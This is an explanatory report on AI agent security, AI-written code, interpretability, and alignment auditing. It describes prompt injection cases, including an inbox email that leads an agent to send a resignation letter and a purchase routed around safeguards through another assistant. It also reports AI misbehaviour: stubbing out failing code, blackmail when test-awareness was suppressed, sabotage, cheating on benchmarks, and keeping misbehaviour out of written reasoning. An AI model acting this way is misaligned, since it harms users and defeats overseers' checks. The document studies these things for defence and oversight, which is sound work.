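The best argument for releasing these agents is that a complete fix may never come. Nobody has solved email fraud either, and people still find email worth using because they can limit the losses. On this view, a developer should make attacks difficult, restrict what a successful attack can do, and fix weaknesses quickly.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator shows how the agent would respond, including the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers can't see. The attacking model then revises the injection and tries again. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent to resist the attacks that succeed, and uses records of those attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards.

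OpenAI released a retrained agent to all Atlas users after its automated testing exposed a new class of prompt injection attacks. In one attack the testing found, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email in the inbox caused the agent to send the chief executive a resignation letter.

The company also instructs the agent to get the user's approval before consequential actions such as buying something or sending an email. It advises people to use logged-out mode when a task doesn't need their accounts, and to give specific instructions, since a broad one like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" makes it easier for an attacker to manipulate the agent.

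OpenAI's defence also includes learning from use, in line with its policy of iterative deployment, and it feeds real attackers' methods back into training. That is a good reason to expect agents to improve after release, but a weaker reason for releasing them when OpenAI did, because the company could have done more of the search for attacks before launch. Its automated attacker discovered strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports.

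### What the safeguards leave open

User confirmation works only if the agent asks at the right time and the user reads the question. OpenAI tested its confirmation policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent, but the rate of data leaks only from 14.1 to 8.8 per cent. For Astra, which was much safer without the policy, unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent and data leaks barely changed. The tests did not cover prompt injection, in which an attacker might try to stop the agent from asking.

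In those tests, the policy was written as instructions to the model, so an injection that changes what the model does could also change whether it asks for approval. A separate program that blocks every payment until the user approves it would be stronger, for the same reason that the Therac-20's circuits were stronger than software checks. Even then, people may approve out of habit, as the Therac-25's operators did.

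Another of Zenity's experiments shows how an agent can get around a good safeguard by using a system that a different company controls. OpenAI's protections stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon, but when the researchers had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant to do it, the assistant completed the order.

David C recommends designing systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. He describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using powers the outsider doesn't have. He advises limiting the model's powers with ordinary software, which follows fixed rules, and quotes the principle that when a model reads something from another party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent that has read a stranger's email, for example, should be able to do only what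 its owner would let the stranger do. He says a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

This would prevent a great deal of harm but make agents much less useful. An agent under that rule could read an emailed invoice but not pay it. People want browser agents largely because they combine access to private accounts, outside information and the power to act, which is the same combination an attacker needs.

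Nobody knows how to make a model reliably separate data from instructions, but developers already know enough to decide how much access to give an agent. OpenAI acted on its knowledge by adding safeguards, but it left users to choose logged-out mode, and many of them will never have heard of prompt injection. The case for shipping is good for an agent that reads public pages or drafts replies for someone to check, but much weaker for one that can move money or send messages unattended, particularly when the harm would fall on others, like the WhatsApp contacts in Zenity's test.

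### The record of harm so far

Most publicly known cases are demonstrations by researchers. Staufer and colleagues found reported incidents or security concerns for eight of the 30 agents, but a concern can be a flaw reported before any criminal used it. There appears to be no reliable public count of the money or data lost to prompt injection.

Attackers are trying to exploit this weakness. ilsoftware.it cites a Google analysis of public web archives that found 32 per cent more malicious content in February 2026 than in November 2025. That figure measures attempts, and it means little without the starting number. Unit 42, the research division of the security company Palo Alto Networks, dated the first large-scale indirect attacks in real use to late 2025. These attacks included attempts to evade checks on advertisements and to extract the hidden instructions of commercial systems, both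 much less serious than stealing from bank accounts.

The lack of documented large losses may mean that the safeguards are working, or that criminals still find it easier to deceive people than agents. Some attacks may also go unnoticed, because an agent can leak a document and still give the user the summary they asked for. SQL injection gives some reason for caution, because programmers learned of it in the 1990s but attacks peaked only around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases and few had protected them. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software.

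The record so far also comes largely from agents that wait to be given a task. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about always-on agents called "dots". An agent that works all day will read far more text from strangers, often with nobody watching.

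## Software written by AI faster than people can review it

Software companies already leave AI agents to work for hours or days without anyone watching every step, and they ship code that no employee wrote and perhaps none has read. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of its new code. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to the main version of its programs in May.

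Both companies sell AI coding tools, and both reported their own figures. The share of new code written by AI also doesn't show how much of that code a person checked. Outsiders can estimate this share for published code, but not for a company's private code. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) did so in *Who is using AI to code?* by training a neural network to spot functions written by AI.

### A company that doubled its output

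Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues review before anyone merges it. Review catches faults and keeps more than one person familiar with the code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged, and gave them a year to do it. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

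It did not reach the target until the tenth month. The table shows the change over the study. Output is measured from early 2025, for the 564 developers who were active in at least three months.

| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
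| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but AI may not have caused all of that. A study by He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, and used developers whose AI use had not changed to account for other changes at the company. Output rose by about 12 per cent when someone started using AI and kept growing with use. The main estimate is a gain of 46 per cent by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave much smaller average gains, neither statistically significant at the usual level, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

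The strain on reviewers is easier to see. The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent. Together, these figures imply roughly nine times as many unreviewed pull requests as before.

### What merge and revert rates can show

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9 to 15 per cent. Even a steady rate would be weak evidence about code quality, because worse code can merge at the same rate if reviewers become more lenient.

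Reverts are more informative because they undo merged changes, usually after something has gone wrong. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. If AI had been producing badly broken code, developers would probably have had to undo more of it, so the drop is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

But a change is reverted only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change rather than patch it. An undiscovered security hole produces no reverts, and neither does code that works today but will be hard to modify next year. The Therac-25's faults similarly went unnoticed for a long time because ordinary use rarely triggered them.

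The share of reverts can also fall while their number rises. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer produced 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts, so the share of reverts fell by about a fifth. The rate per mile mattered most for steamboat passengers because each travelled on one boat at a time, but people who use a program are exposed to all its faults, so the total matters more to them.

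The number of pull requests that fixed bugs grew even faster, to 2.6 times its earlier level. Developers may have been using AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been fixing new ones that AI had introduced. The data that He and colleagues had could not show which explanation was right.

### More code than releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI with similar ones and compared how their work changed. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40 per cent. The cumulative gain was 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous agents.

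Most of that gain did not reach users. The developers started 50 per cent more projects and made 30 per cent more releases, according to MIT Sloan. Across four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use.

They attribute this to human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity that low means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula shows how strong the effect can be. If a is the amount of work done by AI, h is the amount done by people, and both are equally important (an assumption made here for simplicity), then:

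output = (0.5 × a⁻³ + 0.5 × h⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If a and h both start at 1, output is 1. Increasing a by 180 per cent, to 2.8, raises output only to 1.24. Even with unlimited AI work, output would not exceed 1.26, because people would still be doing the same amount of testing, reviewing and deciding what to release.

A bottleneck in code review can be useful for safety. If releases lag behind code because people are still checking it, the need for assurance is slowing deployment, as Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A firm can reduce that delay by letting AI check the code too, as the company that He and colleagues studied did.

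### Moving Bun to another language

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. People download it more than 22 million times a month, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on it. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to move all 535,496 lines of its code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days.

Sumner (2026) writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he was tired of memory bugs. In Zig, programmers release memory by hand, and a program can crash if they release it too early or twice. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a working program, rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to move Bun from Zig to Rust, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features. Claude's work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

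Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an Anthropic model before its release, so his account also advertises his employer's product. But it is unusually detailed and includes many of the mistakes.

About 64 copies of Claude worked at once, writing up to 1,300 lines of code a minute. The finished change added more than a million lines. A person would have to read 63 lines a minute, day and night, to read a million lines in 11 days.

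### What stood in for reading

Bun's existing automated tests were written in a third language, so Sumner could run them on both the old and new versions. On Linux, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million individual checks. He merged the new code once every test passed on every platform and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

Sumner says he skipped or deleted no tests. Critics say some tests were changed so the Rust version would pass, according to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*. Both could be true, because a test can be changed without being skipped or deleted.

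For each piece of work, one copy of Claude wrote the code and at least two others reviewed it for faults. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. They caught some serious mistakes, including code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same memory twice.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching and correcting this process. When he asked for code that compiled, for example, Claude replaced some failing functions with empty ones. He also checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies, and read "a lot of the code" alongside the original, though he doesn't say how much.

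In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, asks why anyone should trust the tests to catch every fault in a million unreviewed lines when the same tests had missed so many bugs in the Zig version. Kelley isn't neutral, because he had fallen out with Bun over its code quality long before the rewrite. He also overlooks the AI reviewers and Sumner's own reading when he calls the code unreviewed. But he is right that the tests could not show that the new code was free of faults.

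Sumner only had to show that the new version was no worse than the old one. Running the same tests on both versions provides good evidence for that. A translation can also be compared with its original, which most new software doesn't have.

### What people have found since

By July the Bun team knew of 19 faults introduced by the move from Zig to Rust, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. One involved an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. Zig runs the code inside an assertion in every version of a program, but the Rust equivalent is left out of the version users receive. One of Bun's assertions also updated a list of files, so after the move the list still updated in the developers' test version but not in the released one.

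In another case, Claude left a temporary value in the code that cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit.

The count of 19 covers known faults and dates from before the first stable release. Two days after the merge, *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarised a report that code Rust treats as safe could use memory the program had already released. An unofficial changelog, *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), lists fixes for 36 reachable security problems in the week of the merge. It doesn't show how many came from the move to Rust, and some may have been years old. Since then the team has had Claude review the code for security in 11 rounds. It has also run Bun's parsers, the parts that interpret text such as code, on 100 billion automatically generated inputs, which led to about 15 fixes.

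The Rust version also fixed many old bugs, and Sumner lists 128 that were in the last Zig version. In one test, which built the same project 2,000 times, the Zig version's memory use reached 6,745 megabytes, while the Rust version's levelled off at 609. Prisma, a software company that put the Rust version into production, found that it behaved better than the old one under the conditions Prisma cared about, but still thought that people needed to review the translated code.

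Sumner merged the code on 14 May but wrote that he was not yet confident enough to release it. Claude Code started using it on 17 June, which Willison (2026) confirmed by examining the copy on his own computer. Bun published its first stable version in Rust on 20 August (Bun, 2026), so Anthropic gave the new code to Claude Code's users two months before Bun recommended it to everyone else.

Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed", which is good evidence that the new code worked for what Claude Code does most often. It is weaker evidence about the rest of Bun, and very little evidence about security, since users don't notice a hole until someone exploits it. Bun fixed 202 issues in its September update and 166 in one on 10 October, but it doesn't separately count those caused by the move, so these later releases can't settle the matter either.

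### Whether developers still understand the code

Research on understanding is mixed. He et al. cite a study by Martin-Lopez et al., which found that AI assistants weaken developers' understanding of their code and their sense of owning it. They also cite a controlled experiment by Borg et al., in which code written with AI was no harder for other developers to maintain than code written without it.

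The two findings are compatible because code can be readable even if the person who submitted it never read it closely. Someone can still learn how the code works, but they have to spend time doing so, perhaps during an emergency. Review used to spread that knowledge routinely, but at the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests on which a person commented fell by almost half.

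Developers lost less understanding of Bun's code than the speed of the work suggests, because Claude translated it from Zig to Rust file by file and kept the structure. Sumner argues that anyone who understood the Zig code can understand the Rust, and Prisma's engineers found the new version easier to contribute to.

A new feature has no older version that somebody already knows. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a developer who uses Bun, counted 15,800 changes in one month from the project's bot and 790 from Sumner. More than 5,000 pull requests were waiting. He quotes Sumner saying most of them now come from "Claude prompting Claude".

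### When an AI reviewer misses what the writer missed

One possible solution is to have AI review code as quickly as it writes it. Bun's AI reviewers found real faults and could read every line, which no person could have done in the time available. How much a second or third AI reviewer adds depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first.

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, only 4 per cent of faults get past both. If the second reviewer misses half of the faults the first one missed, 10 per cent get through. If the second misses all of them, 20 per cent get through, the same as with one reviewer. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to running several versions of one program.

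Reviews of scientific papers provide some evidence that AI reviewers' criticisms overlap. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature family journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for two human reviewers and 5.1 per cent for one AI and one human. When an AI reviewer raised a point that no human had, it was correct 81.8 per cent of the time.

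If code review works similarly, adding an AI reviewer to a human one is well worth it, and replacing the human with another AI loses more than it appears to. But papers are very different from code, and He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate AI code reviewers.

An AI reviewer is most likely to share the writer's blind spots when both are the same model. Giving the reviewer a separate conversation, as Sumner did, keeps it from being persuaded by the writer's reasoning but doesn't supply knowledge that the model lacks. The faulty assertion got past the writer and the reviewers, all copies of Claude, although human reviewers might easily have missed it too. A different model may help. But if the instructions a reviewer is checking against are wrong, any reviewer, human or AI, can approve the wrong program, and that program can also pass tests that an AI writes from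 those instructions.

A check that works differently from the others is less likely to miss the same errors. Rust's compiler is one such check, because it applies fixed rules to every line, however plausible the code looks, and in effect proves that certain memory errors cannot happen. This is a limited kind of formal verification, and it doesn't show whether Bun does what its users want.

The proof also depends on how programmers label their code. They can mark a block of code "unsafe", which lets it do things the compiler can't check and which they must then check themselves. The memory problem reported in May came from a function that lacked this label, so the compiler let other code rely on it.

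In July about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines were in unsafe blocks, where the compiler helps engineers least. Nobody could have read a million lines in 11 days, but a few engineers could read those 27,000 carefully in weeks.

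## How much developers can explain about their own models

Bun's engineers can't inspect Claude line by line, as they can the code it wrote, because Claude's behaviour comes from weights that nobody set by hand. In *An Alien Mind*, published in September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, describes how little the people who train such models can predict about them.

Pachocki calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments and says the results sometimes surprise the company. OpenAI tries to make testable predictions, but he says the results get harder to interpret as models become more capable. Training also tends to improve easily measured skills faster than others, so rising mathematics scores may be poor evidence of a model's judgement.

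As Pachocki puts it, the field has no satisfactory theory of generalisation. Developers therefore can't predict from a model's training how it will behave in situations the training didn't cover. They have to test it in new situations, and they can't test every one.

This is a particular problem for alignment. One common method rewards a model when its actions fit a set of written principles, usually as judged by another AI. Pachocki says this can work very well in the average case but depends on whether the training covered the right situations. Another method uses training texts that encourage good behaviour, but later training on very hard tasks can teach a model to bend its principles to achieve the goal. Pachocki therefore thinks that testing whether alignment methods work is arguably more important now than the methods themselves.

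These admissions don't help OpenAI sell models, which makes them easier to believe. His view that a theory is unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI is more convenient for a company that builds such AI, although he also wants the industry to slow down.

### Why written reasoning is becoming a weaker check

OpenAI checks a model's alignment mainly by monitoring its chain of thought. This depends on the company training its reasoning models by rewarding the result while trying to avoid rewarding or penalizing the reasoning, so a model has no direct incentive to keep a bad plan out of its chain of thought. If a hard problem also requires the model to write out its steps, a monitor can see part of how the model reached the answer.

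OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users when it released o1-preview in 2024. Pachocki says the main purpose was to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look good. If users had complained about alarming passages, OpenAI would have had a reason to train those passages away, which would have made the reasoning less useful as evidence.

According to Pachocki, OpenAI's evaluations indicate that it can rely on this check less and less. He gives three reasons:

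- Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining has made models much more capable without any written reasoning. A model that can answer at once leaves no steps to read.

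Researchers have also found that training can lead models to keep misbehaviour out of their written reasoning, as Turing Post notes.

Developers can still learn a good deal by reading a model's reasoning. Tang and colleagues did this and found that chatbots often gave in to a mistaken user while their reasoning still contained the correct position. But the effect of better pretraining will be hard to reverse, because developers want models that can do more with fewer steps. Pachocki hopes to combine the chain of thought with monitors that directly read the network's internal activity.

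### Tracing one answer through a model

A language model processes text in layers. For each word or piece of a word, every layer produces a long list of numbers and passes it to the next layer. The model converts the last list into a score for each possible next word, but a person reading the lists in the middle can't tell what they mean.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a way to translate some of those middle lists into words. They call it the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of how each output responds to a small change in each input. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the work, demonstrates it on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The method has four steps:

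1. The researchers run the model on a thousand ordinary texts. They calculate how a small change to the numbers in a middle layer would alter the final layer, both at that word and at later ones.
2. They average these effects. Averaging removes what is peculiar to one text and leaves what each pattern of numbers generally disposes the model to say.
3. They apply the average to the middle layer's numbers for the new prompt and get a ranked list of words. "Spider" appears on the list, although it is in neither the prompt nor the model's answer, "8".
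4. They replace the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant" and let the later layers continue. The model now answers "6".

Apart from a rescaling step, the calculation behind the ranked list is:

word scores = W × J × h

Here h is the list of numbers in the middle layer, J is the average effect of changing them, and W is the table the model uses to turn its final layer into word scores. For example, if raising one of the numbers by 0.1 raises the score for "spider" by 0.3 in one text and 0.1 in another, the average effect is 2 per unit. A value of 1.5 in a new prompt then adds 3 to the score.

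The fourth step matters most because it shows that "spider" helps produce the answer and doesn't just accompany it. The researchers also replaced "France" with "China" while the model answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to fit China, so the model was using one shared pattern for all four questions.

This explains how the model reached an answer, and some of the evidence comes from outside Anthropic. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an openly published model, according to the introduction to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

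### What the lens leaves unexplained

The patterns that the lens finds account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, but when researchers removed them, the model's success at multi-step reasoning fell to almost nothing. The model still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. The lens therefore reveals little about how the model does much of its routine work.

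In one experiment, researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and swapped the model's pattern for "Spanish" with its pattern for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

Even where the lens works, its output is incomplete. It finds only concepts with a one-token name, so "prompt injection" appears as two words that the reader has to combine. It may list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they relate. Some of its lists make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how often this happens. They also don't know what determines which concepts enter this part of the model's processing.

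Asking a model to explain itself is a poor substitute for examining its internals. According to Dehaene and colleagues, Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that a model's account of how it added numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. Anthropic's earlier tracing method produces a diagram of the internal features that led to one particular output. The diagram can show more of the mechanism than a list of words, but someone has to work through each one separately.

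### Using the lens to look for bad behaviour

Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" as this model began its answers, but almost none for a normal model. However, the researchers knew roughly what to look for and chose the list of suspicious words themselves, so an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model has a harder job.

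The lens can also help reveal when a model recognises a test. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did so, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When researchers suppressed the patterns associated with noticing a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test.

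Gurnee and colleagues predicted that if a model reasons with patterns for things it might say, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on what it should say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, then tested it without interrupting. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on one test, and rose to 0.22 when they removed the patterns for words such as "ethical" and "honestly". On a second test, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05 but rose only to 0.23 after the removal, so part of the improvement must have come from something they had not identified.

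Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the lens is enough to monitor a model. A harmful behaviour that training has made automatic might bypass these patterns, as fluent Spanish does.

### Audits are getting harder

Anthropic also audits its models before release by testing their behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested that process on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic without hiding it. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three and flagged neither of the harmless ones. This is encouraging, but a method that catches only 37 per cent of saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in twenty. A saboteur trained to hide its sabotage would also be harder to find.

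In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard", according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Behind the Curtain*. He said auditors would need new techniques, such as interpretability-based ones, to keep up. In an earlier essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he called most current models "pretty well aligned". But after cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe.

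### Testing whether safety improves with capability

Developers would have less to worry about if models automatically became safer as they became more capable. Researchers can check whether this happens by giving many models the same capability and safety tests and comparing the results. For the comparison, they need a single capability score for each model, which they can get with principal component analysis.

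The table shows how this works for four imaginary models. The maths and knowledge columns show how far each model scores above or below average, on a common scale. The first principal component is the combination of tests along which the models differ most. When there are two tests and their scores tend to rise together, it weights them equally, so the capability score is their sum divided by √2. The safety columns rank the models from 1 (least safe) to 4 (safest).

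| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capability score | Avoiding false statements | Resisting flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.34 | −1.20 | −1.80 | 1 | 3 |
| B | −0.45 | −0.60 | −0.74 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 1.34 | 1.40 | 1.94 | 3 | 2 |

Spearman's correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. If d is the difference between a model's capability rank and its safety rank, and n is the number of models, then:

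correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 2 for false statements, which gives a correlation of 1 − 12/60, or 0.8, and to 10 for flattery, which gives 1 − 60/60, or 0. The more capable of these models usually make fewer false statements but are no better at resisting flattery.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 26 chat models and 12 capability tests. The first principal component captured 71 per cent of the variation in the capability scores. The paper found that scores on many safety benchmarks largely followed capability, so a company could train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress in safety.

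A high correlation between capability and scores on a safety test can also be good news. If more capable models invent fewer facts, users benefit whether or not safety research caused the improvement. But the developer should not expect such a test to show what its safety work contributed, or to reveal failures that greater capability doesn't fix.

### Which failures shrink as models improve

More recently, researchers have looked for tests whose scores don't simply follow capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily a model will use dangerous capabilities when it has the chance. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audits benchmarks for agents, including tests of misaligned behaviour and of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). In the table, a positive number means more capable models tended to be safer.

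| Safety measure | Study | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of conversation (MT-Bench) | Ren and colleagues | 0.79 |
| Users' preferred answers (Chatbot Arena) | Ren and colleagues | 0.62 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | *Safety, or Just Capability?* | 0.34 |
| Not using dangerous capabilities | *PropensityBench* | 0.10 |
| Avoiding misaligned behaviour | *Safety, or Just Capability?* | −0.16 |

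The studies used different models and capability scores, so small differences between rows mean little. They also define safety differently. Ren and colleagues included Chatbot Arena because people had used it to measure alignment, while *PropensityBench* used the same leaderboard, by then called LMArena, to measure capability. The GPT-4o update makes it hard to treat users' preferences as a measure of safety.

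*Safety, or Just Capability?* reports a correlation of −0.45 between capability and avoiding misaligned behaviour among its first 21 models, which suggests that more capable models behaved worse. But the correlation was 0.07 among 19 models added later, and it shrank to −0.16 across all 40. Within individual companies it averaged close to zero, while models of similar capability from different companies had different safety scores. This suggests that how a company trains its models matters more for safety than how capable they are.

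Failures that come from a lack of knowledge or skill seem the most likely to shrink. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models are better calibrated, meaning their confidence more closely matches how often they are right, but that many other safety properties show flat or mixed trends and some get worse. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that models became more aware of risks as they grew, but that further growth could undo this by making them help too readily.

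Newer models can be more capable but little better at avoiding social harms. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests whether models can apply human rights to people's actual circumstances. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1-sol had the highest capability score of the 15 models, 1.06 points above Kimi K2.6, but scored barely higher than Kimi K2.6 on avoiding harm.

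Training can change whether a larger model is more sycophantic than a smaller one. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.94 for sycophancy and the smaller Flash model scored 1.71, with higher scores being worse. In the next generation, Pro scored 1.46 and Flash 1.53. Google may have changed its training, but outsiders can't confirm that. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) similarly found that training agents specifically for safety made them much less vulnerable to attacks than general improvements in capability would predict.

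### Automated researchers

If targeted training is what works, developers need to find good training methods quickly. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported that AI agents could do much of this work. The project, part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, provides some of the best evidence that safety research can catch up.

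Chen and colleagues chose ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, prompt injection and reward hacking. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the existing research and proposed ways to retrain a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents shared their results and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

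share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Raising a score from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark would score zero overall, however well it did on the others. The agents never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark secret.

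For each failure, the leading method beat the original model on the secret benchmark. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and usually reduced the failures in simulated conversations. These results are much better evidence than a high score on the tests used for training.

The mitigation was only partial, however. The agents closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception, according to Anthropic. For sycophancy, the complete system closed only about 23 to 29 per cent in Chen and colleagues' tests of its components. The treated models also got worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops fell within the margin of error, but the check for side effects was too imprecise to reject a method unless scores fell by more than about 11 to 13 points.

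The approach was tested on small models, so it may not work on a frontier model. In an early test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, using only about 2,400 training examples. The resulting model had an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full training. But the score came from the same kind of simulated audit that Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve results on, so it is weaker evidence than a result on a secret benchmark.

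### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, covering seven of the ten failures. Each person had worked in AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop a method. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the humans. For deception, the best human idea closed 20 per cent of the gap.

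The humans were at a large disadvantage because, unlike the agents, they could not test their ideas and improve them. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also note that researchers at leading companies might have produced stronger ideas with more time and resources.

The comparison also favoured the agents because Chen and colleagues compared the best of roughly 150 automated methods with a handful of human ideas, and the top score among many is likely to be partly luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error typically shifted each score by 5 points, the highest score would be about 13 points too high on average. That much error could reverse a close result, but it could not explain the 65-point difference for deception.

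In a second experiment, which avoids the main unfairness, Chen and colleagues gave agents a human idea as a starting point and let them improve it. These agents did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. The human ideas apparently added little to what the agents could find in published research, though people produced that research too.

An agent also cost much less, about $4 an hour compared with the $150 that Chen and colleagues paid the researchers. Even if a good human researcher would do better in a fair comparison, a company can afford to try many more ideas with agents.

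### Known failures and unknown ones

Fixing ten known failures provides only indirect evidence about undiscovered ones. The secret benchmarks tested the same ten problems in new forms, such as a new set of games or a different subject. A harder test would hide one failure entirely from the agents, have them fix the other nine, and then measure whether the tenth had improved.

One of the study's results suggests that such a test might be hard to pass. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvement did not carry over to other tests of the same failure. Chen and colleagues also warn that fixing one failure can make another worse, and they acknowledge that the agents need a benchmark to improve against. Some failures may lack benchmarks because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to bother measuring, and those failures could become dangerous in stronger models.

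The work could still reduce the harm from unknown failures by helping developers fix them sooner once they are discovered. OpenAI could restore an old version of GPT-4o within a day, but it then needed a way to train the flattery out of later models. If agents can find a promising method in two days, more of a company's researchers can look for new problems.

Some people at Anthropic hope for much more. *Alignment is not solved* argues that if humans could work out how to align an AI far more intelligent than themselves, an automated researcher of human ability could too. That follows if the automated researcher is both able and honest, but someone still has to judge whether its answer is right. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score. The cheating was fairly easy to catch because the agents did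 not try hard to hide it, and the benchmarks provided an independent check on the results.

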